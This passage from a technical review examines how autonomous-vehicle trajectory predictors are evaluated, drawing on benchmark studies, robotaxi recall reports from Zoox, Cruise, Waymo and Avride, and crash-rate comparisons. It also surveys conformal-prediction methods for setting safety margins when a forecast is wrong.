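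*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also gives evidence that plans closer to the human path do not always lead to better driving. In one set of simulated drives, plans from episodes that ended in a collision lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed episodes. Slow, dense traffic may explain part of this difference, since it could produce both shorter distances and more collisions. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a correction that moved the planned paths by only centimetres. It raised the closed-loop scores of two models by 16.5 and 9.5 points, even though it left one model's path slightly further from the human's.

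Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested on both open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36 (p = 0.43). The negative sign is expected, since lower error should mean a better score, but seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Across eight planners, closed-loop score correlated much more strongly, at 0.90, with an open-loop score based on whether the planned path hits anything, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Progress alone correlated at 0.83. Collision avoidance correlated at only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored about 98 out of 100 on it.

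SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, ranked third of the eight planners in the open-loop test and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of the closed-loop test used here scores slow driving separately and allows more time, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

The main evidence for a link between forecast accuracy and closed-loop performance comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues turned a series of forecasting networks into planners with a short round of extra training, then tested each one in 30-second simulations. Failures fell steadily as the networks grew, and so did forecast errors. They argue that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared networks that differed in design, size and training objective. Their own networks differed only in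 scale, and they adjusted every planner to be about equally assertive.

Both findings can be true, because a lower error within one family of models usually reflects better modelling of traffic, while a lower error between families may reflect a quirk of the design that has no bearing on driving. The Waymo test also makes open-loop and closed-loop scores more likely to agree, because it counts a drive as a failure if the vehicle causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. A planner that copies human paths closely will do well on both measures. Even within one approach, better open-loop scores don't always mean better driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that extra training data kept improving open-loop scores in a regular way but did not improve closed-loop driving indefinitely.

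### Simulated drivers who are all alike

A closed-loop test can only expose failures that its simulated traffic can cause. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars follow the IDM, usually with one setting for all of them. If every simulated driver keeps the same time gap and brakes alike, the test can't show whether a predictor would misjudge an unusual driver. Tran and colleagues trained their predictors on traffic from the same simulator that they later used for the drives, so their test also didn't include unfamiliar kinds of drivers.

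Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that an IDM car reacts only to the car ahead, so it ignores a vehicle signalling to merge from the next lane, then brakes too hard once that vehicle has merged. An aggressive planner can benefit from such passive traffic. Some of the best rule-based planners also use the IDM to generate their own paths, so they are tested in traffic that follows the same model they do.

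Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars nearest the vehicle with a network trained on real traffic. By their measure of variety, recorded traffic scored 0.988, the network 0.987 and the IDM 0.841. They then tested the same planners in both kinds of traffic. These are the scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes:

| What drives the vehicle | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
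|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |

A rule-based planner scored higher than the human who had driven the scene when the surrounding cars followed IDM, but the human scored far higher than any planner in the learned traffic. This is good evidence that the IDM cars did not behave like the people they replaced. The learned planners' gains are harder to interpret, because traffic that imitates recorded drivers suits a planner trained to do the same.

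Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners with the same kind of substitution, using a different network, and got a different overall result. Nearly all scores fell in the learned traffic, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns. Performance declined in simple scenes for learned planners and in difficult scenes for rule-based ones. In the hardest cases, the learned planners failed abruptly, while the rule-based planners still handled basic driving reasonably well. In both studies, IDM traffic distorted the ranking of planners, but the results differ on whether it makes learned planners look better or worse.

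The replacement traffic doesn't fully reproduce the variety of human driving either. To make their simulation repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had every simulated driver take the single most likely action at each step, so a driver who would take a short gap one time in five never takes it.

Distribution shift can also work in reverse, when planners trained on recorded human driving struggle among simulated drivers that follow a formula. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation-trained planners scored 85 to 90 among replayed human traffic but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. A planner trained by trial and error in simulation scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with IDM traffic, close to the 92 of the best rule-based planners.

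### How people drive near automated vehicles

Real drivers may change their behaviour because an autonomous vehicle is present. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared drivers who moved into the lane ahead of a Waymo car (706 cases) with those who moved in ahead of a human-driven car in the same recordings (3,172 cases). The median gap on entry was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of the human-driven cars. Among cases with similar speeds (291 and 1,007), the medians changed little, to 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

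Nobody told these drivers anything about the Waymo car, though its sensors make it easy to recognise. Some details count against the interpretation that they expected it to give way. Cut-ins under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% against 14.4%. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of it, the gap to the car that moved in was steady or growing. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that, by leaving more room, the Waymo car may itself create the gaps that drivers use. They also assume that the car was driving itself throughout, but Waymo records some of its driving with a person at the wheel, as in Baniodeh and colleagues' data.

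Earlier studies disagree on whether people drive differently around automated vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an automated vehicle. They also cite studies by Wen and colleagues and by Rahmati and colleagues, which found that people followed automated vehicles at shorter distances. *In the driver's mind* (2024) tested overtaking in a driving simulator, with either an automated or a human-driven car coming the other way, and found no difference between the two. Its participants knew which kind of car was coming but had heard nothing about how the automated one would behave.

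That paper suggests an explanation for the conflicting findings on gaps. Drivers took smaller gaps in two of the experiments it cites, one by Soni and colleagues and one by Trende and colleagues. In both, the researchers had described the automated vehicle's behaviour to participants to influence how they saw it. Three other studies that gave no such description found no significant difference. What people believe about the vehicle may therefore matter more than whether it is automated. If so, the effect should grow in cities where drivers have learned from experience that these cars give way. The economist Adam Millard-Ball has argued from game theory that if a vehicle always yields, everyone else's best move is to go first.

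Automation can also change traffic without changing drivers' habits. In a simulator study of motorway ramps, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that a larger share of automated trucks reduced the proportion of time drivers spent following at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers were behind trucks more often and left more room behind them, not because they had become more careful. Preferred time gaps also varied more between episodes within a driver's own drive than between drivers, much as in the motorway recordings.

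The trucks changed only the mix of situations, and a predictor trained on enough car drivers behind trucks can handle that change. If drivers cut in closer because the vehicle is automated, their response has changed, and the predictor would need both an input that marks the vehicle as automated and training data from drivers who had encountered one.

Once its fleet is on the road, a company can collect such data and retrain the predictor, but the recordings show how people treated the version of the vehicle that was driving at the time. If engineers respond to close cut-ins by adding two metres to the vehicle's safety margin, as Alhuraish and colleagues recommend, other drivers will have more room to cut in. If the next version yields less, drivers may stop trying to cut in. Either change would make the predictor's newest training data out of date from the day of the release.

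## Reports from autonomous vehicles on public roads

On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car that had edged out of a driveway and stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the collision to a wrong prediction. When a car slowly approaches the robotaxi's lane from a driveway and then stops, the software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane. The robotaxi plans its path around that prediction and cannot react in time.

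Zoox did not describe the path itself. If the robotaxi was going to pass just behind the car, this was a timing error.

Zoox halted all its driverless vehicles after the collision. By 10 April, it had found through simulation and analysis that the fault arose only above 40 mph, so it restarted service in areas where all the roads were slower than that. On 11 April it confirmed the root cause and began testing new software in simulation and on cars with a driver on board. The update passed the company's safety clearance on 15 April and was on every vehicle in public use by 17 April. A recall of this kind is a public notice about software that the company has already replaced on its own vehicles.

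The 40 mph threshold probably reflects stopping distance, since at lower speeds the robotaxi could make the same wrong forecast and still stop in time. The affected software had been on the road for eight months before the collision, so the same error may have occurred many times without consequence.

### Which difficulty the Las Vegas collision illustrates

The most informative word in Zoox's account is "confident", which the summary in NHTSA's letter *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) omits. A calibrated predictor would have assigned substantial probability to both going and waiting, and a cautious planner would then have slowed down. The collision is therefore good evidence that the software handled stochasticity badly.

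This one encounter is weak evidence about the other three difficulties. It doesn't show whether the driver always stops at that point (heterogeneity) or meant to go but changed their mind on seeing the robotaxi (time variation). Distribution shift is also possible, because Zoox did not report whether its training data lacked such scenes. The fix suggests that the individual driver mattered little, since one release corrected the fault for every car that creeps out and stops, without using information about who is driving.

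Updating the predictor during driving would probably not have prevented this collision. Until the car stopped, its motion agreed with the forecast, so the predictor had no error to learn from. A filter that carried the latest motion forward would, if anything, have made the forecast more confident.

### A driver in the wrong lane

In an earlier case in San Francisco on 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A Toyota Prius came towards it at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, so the car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The Prius instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise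 car's rear right side.

The lane made a right turn likely, but the speed was evidence against one. At the tyre friction that Bahari and colleagues assumed, a car can take a bend of 10 metres' radius at no more than about 30 km/h, less than half the Prius's speed. The Prius could not have made a tight turn unless its driver was about to brake hard. A predictor that used both the lane and the speed would have treated turning and going straight as possible. Nobody knows whether the driver habitually used turning lanes to pass other traffic or changed plan at the last moment, so this collision doesn't separate differences between drivers from changes in one driver over time either.

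Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in several million.

The parties described the fault differently. Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022) quotes the recall report as saying that the software may "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" when a road user suddenly changes course. Cruise maintained that its car had chosen the less dangerous of two risks, and the police held the other driver mostly at fault. In an attachment to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise says it filed because NHTSA suggested a recall as the right way to inform the public. It adds that its new software improved prediction in similar conditions and would have chosen a path that avoided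 the collision.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Two reports from Zoox in April 2024 led to an investigation. In both crashes, a test vehicle with a safety driver braked hard and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Zoox said that in Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside the vehicle. In San Francisco, Zoox said, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly from behind and moved across the back of the vehicle from left to right, and the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision".

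Only the San Francisco case involves a forecast of another road user's path, and even there Zoox may have meant the software's estimate of collision risk. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of them causing injury, but doesn't break these down by cause. Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the collisions minor. It had already updated the software when it filed recall 25E-019 in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position".

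Cruise had a similar dispute with NHTSA. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related to sudden braking when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind. The possible causes are a wrong forecast of the follower's path, reduced sensor precision at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise did not estimate how many collisions each cause explains, so forecasting errors might account for all eight or none. Cruise rejected NHTSA's conclusion, citing data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

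These cases show how an unnecessary precaution can injure someone. They are poor evidence about differences between drivers, because any predictor has very little time when a motorcycle approaches fast from behind.

### Two buses and a towed pickup

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled towards the kerb to turn right, but sandbags blocked its way. It waited for some vehicles to pass, then moved back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph. According to the company's account, now published as Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield.

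Google ran thousands of variations of the incident in simulation and changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. Of these cases, this one shows most clearly that drivers act differently, but the difference is between classes of vehicle, which can be identified from camera images. A fixed-parameter predictor can represent this difference if vehicle type has enough influence on the forecast.

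Seven years later, a Cruise car hit a bus for a different reason. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated bus, whose two sections bend at a joint, pulled out from a stop in San Francisco. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but then the rear section blocked their view of the front. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and pull the rear along. The bus was slowing down, and the car ran into the back of it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. The error came from how the software handled a partly hidden articulated bus, rather than from differences between drivers.

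Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a December 2023 collision in Phoenix between one of its cars and a pickup being towed. The pickup was facing backwards and hung at an angle with its rearmost wheels turned, so it didn't follow in line behind the tow truck. The tow truck was driving along the shared center turn lane, and part of the pickup was in the lane to the right, where the Waymo car was. The software "incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the pickup, which nobody was driving. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

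The second contact illustrates the problem with fixed parameters, because both cars had the same weights and so were prone to the same error. It is also the case where online adaptation was most likely to help. The pickup stuck out at a steady angle, so forecasts that it would move into line would have been wrong in the same direction for as long as the car watched it, and a Kalman update corrects that kind of error. The first car's corrections would have helped the second only if the fleet had shared them within minutes.

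### Recalls with other stated causes

Companies have attributed many recalls of automated vehicles to causes other than forecasting. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose cars carry passengers in Dallas with a safety operator on board. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. The regulator wrote of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" and didn't mention prediction.

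Avride recalled the software of 223 vehicles in August, attributing the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026). The phrase resembles Zoox's but describes the vehicle's own movements. A car that moves into an occupied lane may have mispredicted what the other driver would do, or may have given that driver too little weight when choosing a path. Avride's remedy limits lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict, which would help in either case, so the recall isn't evidence about forecasting.

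Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns its software losing track of a person close to the vehicle. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which covers software in use until December, concerns vehicles crossing lane lines unnecessarily near intersections.

### Crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers

If fixed parameters made robotaxis unsafe in general, their crash rates should be high, but the published figures are well below those of human drivers. The largest set is Waymo's own. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

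| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row, about 3 in the first, 182 in the second and 80 in the third. They account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

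The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. They also multiply the recorded rate by about 1.5 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

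The crash types bear more directly on forecasting. These are the counts for crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
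| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Crashes at intersections, where a driver's decision to go or wait matters most, show one of the largest reductions, with the lower end of the 95% interval at about 94%. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction in this table, with an interval from about 36% to 58%. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, though the Zoox and Cruise recalls show that sudden braking can contribute. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types across companies, explains that a large share doesn't imply a high rate, because a crash type that falls by less than the total becomes a larger share of the crashes that remain.

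The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and also found the largest reduction in intersection crashes. An earlier study, from 2024, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Since then, the reduction has stayed about the same while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities, although the method of calculating the benchmark has also changed. In Atlanta, with only 8.6 million miles, Waymo had about seven injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 55, a reduction of 74% to 95%. Predictors are less accurate in unfamiliar cities, but this has not visibly increased crashes there.

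Insurance claims give another check because they depend partly on who was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, they were 86% and 90% lower.

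An independent comparison found a smaller but still large difference. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Austin was an exception to the good results (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026).

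Waymo's own ranking of the cities is nearly the reverse, with a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco and 71% for Phoenix. These reductions depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the 1.95 for Phoenix, partly because of the weighting towards busy districts. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. The exact size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, especially for individual cities, but the police-report, insurance and IIHS comparisons all show one.

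### How fleets with frozen parameters keep crash rates low

An autonomous vehicle can have a low crash rate without forecasting every driver accurately, because replanning several times a second corrects most errors before they matter and the vehicle can leave enough room for the rest. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which shortens their stopping distance. The cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues measured suggest that the cars also leave generous gaps. In a confusing situation, a Waymo car can also ask a person at a remote centre for more information.

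The companies also choose where to drive. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo says that none of its current cities has much snow, and it leaves its limited freeway mileage out of the comparison. After collisions, Zoox kept its robotaxis off fast roads for a week, and Cruise stopped all unprotected left turns and reduced its service area until it had new software. Such restrictions protect against a known forecasting fault without changing the predictor.

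Releases then correct the fault for the whole fleet. The companies' filings give the dates:

| Recall | Vehicles | Affected software in use from | Collision | Corrected software installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 13 May 2022 | 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 12 January 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 17 March 2022 | 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
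| Zoox, car from driveway | 270 | 1 August 2024 | 8 April 2025 | 16 to 17 April 2025 |

The corrections took between two days and about a month, which is short compared with the time between such situations. The weakness of this method is that each correction in the table came after a collision. Waymo's affected software had been on the road for 21 months before it encountered the off-angle pickup. A release can also introduce a fault, as the January 2023 release did with articulated buses.

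Because of these releases, Waymo's crash rate covers a long series of models, each with fixed parameters. The company pools all its driverless miles, arguing that splitting them by software version would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Its figures are good evidence that models with fixed parameters can be safe if they are replaced regularly, but they don't measure how any one model would perform if left unchanged for years.

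Much of the advantage may also have little to do with forecasting. The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and an automated car does none of these things. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Its reconstruction of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, comes closer to isolating forecasting. In simulation, the Waymo software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the other driver, who had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82%. The second role depends much more on anticipating other people.

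### Errors that leave no public record

Only a handful of collisions, spread over about nine years, have been attributed mainly to a wrong forecast of another road user. The number of recalls can't be turned into a rate, because companies decide whether to file, often under pressure from the regulator. Zoox and Cruise each filed recalls over problems they didn't accept as defects, and another company might have resisted longer.

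The stated causes come from the companies, which hold the recordings and the software, so outsiders can't rerun the forecasts to check them. The companies have an interest in describing a fault as rare and already fixed, and blaming prediction is convenient when the other driver did something odd. Cruise's left turn could equally count as a planning error, since its car braked to a stop where another vehicle could hit it.

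The public data leaves out almost all near misses. NHTSA's order covers only certain crashes, as its notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* confirms. If a robotaxi misjudges a driver and then brakes in time, or if the other driver swerves, nothing appears in the data. The companies do keep such records. Before Avride filed its recall, its safety team reviewed near misses and moments when the operator took over, but the filing doesn't include their number. Without those records, people outside the companies can estimate how often a wrong forecast leads to contact, but not how often it leads to danger. Many of the reported contacts are slight. In 41% of the Waymo collisions reported to NHTSA, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

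The crash comparisons can't show whether online adaptation would help, because none of them compares a fleet that used it with a matching fleet that didn't. A company could test this more easily by replaying the seconds before its own collisions and near misses with a predictor that updates online, and counting how often the forecast became correct early enough for the vehicle to stop. Zoox reproduced the conditions of its Las Vegas collision in simulation in two days, so the tools for such a test exist. None of the companies reported such a test in its recall filings.

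## Methods that keep the vehicle safe when the forecast is wrong

Robotaxi fleets keep their crash rates low partly by leaving a safety margin for wrong forecasts. A margin that is too small can leave the vehicle without enough distance to stop, while one that is too large makes it brake unnecessarily or stand still in traffic. Engineers can set the margin from the predictor's past errors or from the limits of what another car can physically or legally do. They can also keep a moderate margin and widen it only when a detector finds that the scene is unlike the training data.

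### A margin from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a region around the next forecast. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) set out the procedure in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. An engineer runs the finished predictor on recordings that were not in its training data, notes the error of each forecast, and sorts the $n$ errors from smallest to largest. For a target failure rate $\delta$, the radius of the region is the error at position

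$$q=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

With 99 errors and a failure rate of 10%, $q$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 metres, the region is a circle with a radius of 3 metres around each new forecast position, and it will contain the car's true position in at least 90% of new cases.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them, the new one included, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined sorted list, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. The proof assumes nothing about how the predictor works or what shape the errors have, so it holds even for a poor predictor, although the resulting region will be large.

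Very low failure rates require a lot of data. The formula gives a finite region only if $n$ is at least $1/\delta - 1$, which is 9 errors for a 10% failure rate and 999,999 for one in a million. The driving studies below aim for coverage of 80% to 95%. A miss need not cause a crash, since the vehicle replans a fraction of a second later, but a region that fails one time in ten can't be the only protection.

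The procedure works as intended on data like those used to set the margin. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that the procedure brought coverage on motorway recordings close to the 95% target. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested it on 49,787 nuScenes trajectories with a simple predictor that extends each road user's current speed and heading for six seconds. Each trial used 1,000 errors to set the radius and the rest to test it. Coverage averaged 90.1%, with a radius of 24 metres.

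That average does not show how much coverage depends on which 1,000 errors are drawn. Only 55% of the draws gave a region with true coverage of 90% or more, and the others fell slightly short. With a radius of 25 to 27 metres, between about 90% and nearly all of the draws reached the target. An engineer who calibrates once for a whole fleet relies on a single draw, so the larger radius is the sensible choice.

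### Which drivers the 90% leaves out

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so the remaining 10% can contain the drivers who matter for safety. Suppose a predictor forecasts that each of 99 cars waiting at side roads will stay put, and five of them pull out. The other 94 errors are close to zero, so the 90th smallest error, which sets the radius of the prediction region, is also close to zero. The resulting small circle around the stationary car covers about 95% of cases, more than the guaranteed 90%, but excludes every driver who pulled out.

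Exact coverage for every individual case is impossible without trivial regions, such as one that includes everything. *CHOIR* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the severity of crash injuries, cites proofs of this by Vovk in 2012 and by Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani in 2021. Researchers therefore define groups in advance and calibrate each group separately, but this is unreliable when the groups are small. In one study of survey data that *CHOIR* cites, separately calibrating groups of 32 to 355 observations gave worse results than using a single margin for everyone.

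Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) grouped by type of scene in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*. They used nuPlan recordings and a network that forecasts several paths over eight seconds. With a 90% target, they found:

| Type of scene | Coverage | Average area of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 m² |
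| Lane changes | 88.3% | 233 m² |
| Intersections | 91.6% | 691 m² |

Coverage stays near or above the target in every group, but the regions at intersections are seven times the size of those in normal driving. An area of 691 m² equals a square 26 metres on each side, which would fill most junctions. With a looser 80% target, Shu and colleagues estimated that each eight-second forecast was reliable enough to use for 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds in lane changes.

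The coverage figures are also generous, because a forecast counts as covered if the true path stays within the region around any one of the predicted paths. To get the full 90%, a planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them. The groups are types of scene, so the margin for intersections is still an average over cautious and aggressive drivers. Grouping by driver would require the vehicle to identify an unfamiliar driver's type within seconds.

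### Calibrating the vehicle's own clearance

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) directly calibrates the planner's estimate of how close its own path will come to another car, which a region around that car doesn't provide. For each planned path, the method compares the clearance the planner expected with the clearance the path would have had in the recording. The overestimates determine how much to subtract from the next expected clearance.

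One test used 300 nuPlan drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. A rule-based planner chose each path from 15 candidates over four seconds. When the expected clearance came from a single forecast, meeting a 90% target required subtracting 1.43 metres from it, which left 69% of the chosen paths with a clearance of zero or more. When it came from the average over the worst tenth of several sampled futures, the subtraction was only 0.03 metres, and 87% of paths still had a clearance of zero or more. The corrected clearance held in 93.3% of test drives with the single forecast and 96.7% with the sampled futures. Both methods met the target, but the second needed a much smaller correction because its forecast already allowed for bad outcomes.

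Calibrating each city separately gave single-forecast corrections of 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. Each figure depends on a few of the largest overestimates among only 50 drives, and Chang and Ahmed caution against ranking the cities by difficulty. But a vehicle that used the Pittsburgh correction in Singapore would probably have had far too small a margin.

Chang and Ahmed's guarantee limits how often a path passes the check and then comes too close, as a share of all drives, so the share among paths that pass could be higher than 10%. The recorded cars also could not react to the planned path. The researchers ran a similar but uncalibrated check in closed-loop simulation and claimed no guarantee for it. This check left the planner's choice unchanged in 93% of 5,409 planning steps, and the collision score was the same without it.

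### Coverage before and after a shift

If new cases differ from the calibration data, the argument about ranks fails. In *A Unified Perspective*, the researchers set the radius on straight driving and then tested it on turns, where a predictor that extends the current heading does much worse. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* also gives the results of widening the region by a "shift budget", an assumed limit on how different the new errors can be:

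| Margin | Radius | Coverage on turns |
|---|---|---|
| Set on straight driving, no correction | 20 m | 66.9% |
| Plus a budget of 8 m | 31 m | 91.8% |
| Budget of 5 m and 5% of cases | 30 m | 90.5% |
| Same budget, with a guarantee for most calibration draws | 37 m | 96.9% |

A budget of 8 metres means each new error is at most 8 metres larger than a matching old one, so the method adds 8 metres to the radius. A budget of 5% means up to one case in twenty can change by any amount, so the method uses the 95th percentile of the old errors instead of the 90th. Both adjustments restore coverage, but the engineer has to supply the budget beforehand, and without recordings of turns has no reason to choose 8 metres over 2.

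The same experiment found almost no effect from moving between cities. Ninety per cent of errors were below 23.9 metres in Boston and below 23.7 metres in Singapore. This is consistent with the large losses that Feng and colleagues measured between the same two cities, because their network had learned Boston's roads, while the rule tested here extends the current motion and uses nothing learned from either city.

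A shift can also make the region wider than necessary. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a margin set on nuScenes vehicles moving at under 5 m/s covered 89.7% of slow vehicles and 99.8% of fast ones, whose paths are straighter. The paper concludes that coverage survives a change of speed, but a margin set on fast vehicles would presumably have been too narrow for slow ones. The paper also tested pedestrian predictors in filmed scenes absent from their training data, using half of each scene's data to set the margin, and coverage averaged 90.9%. A predictor trained elsewhere can therefore have valid regions as long as the margin is set from its errors in the new location, and a company entering a new city could recalibrate with far less data than it would need to retrain.

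*When Environments Shift* (2026) estimates the shift instead of assuming it. On a simulated two-lane road, the vehicle briefly watches the other road users and measures their average sideways speed. A generative model then produces synthetic forecast errors typical of that speed. The vehicle uses these to set its safety margin, then adds to the margin to cover the remaining mismatch with real errors. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, each planning step took under half a second, compared with about 42 milliseconds without them. Steps that approach half a second are slow for a vehicle that plans several times a second. The method also needs some data from the new conditions, or from similar ones, to decide how much to add to the margin.

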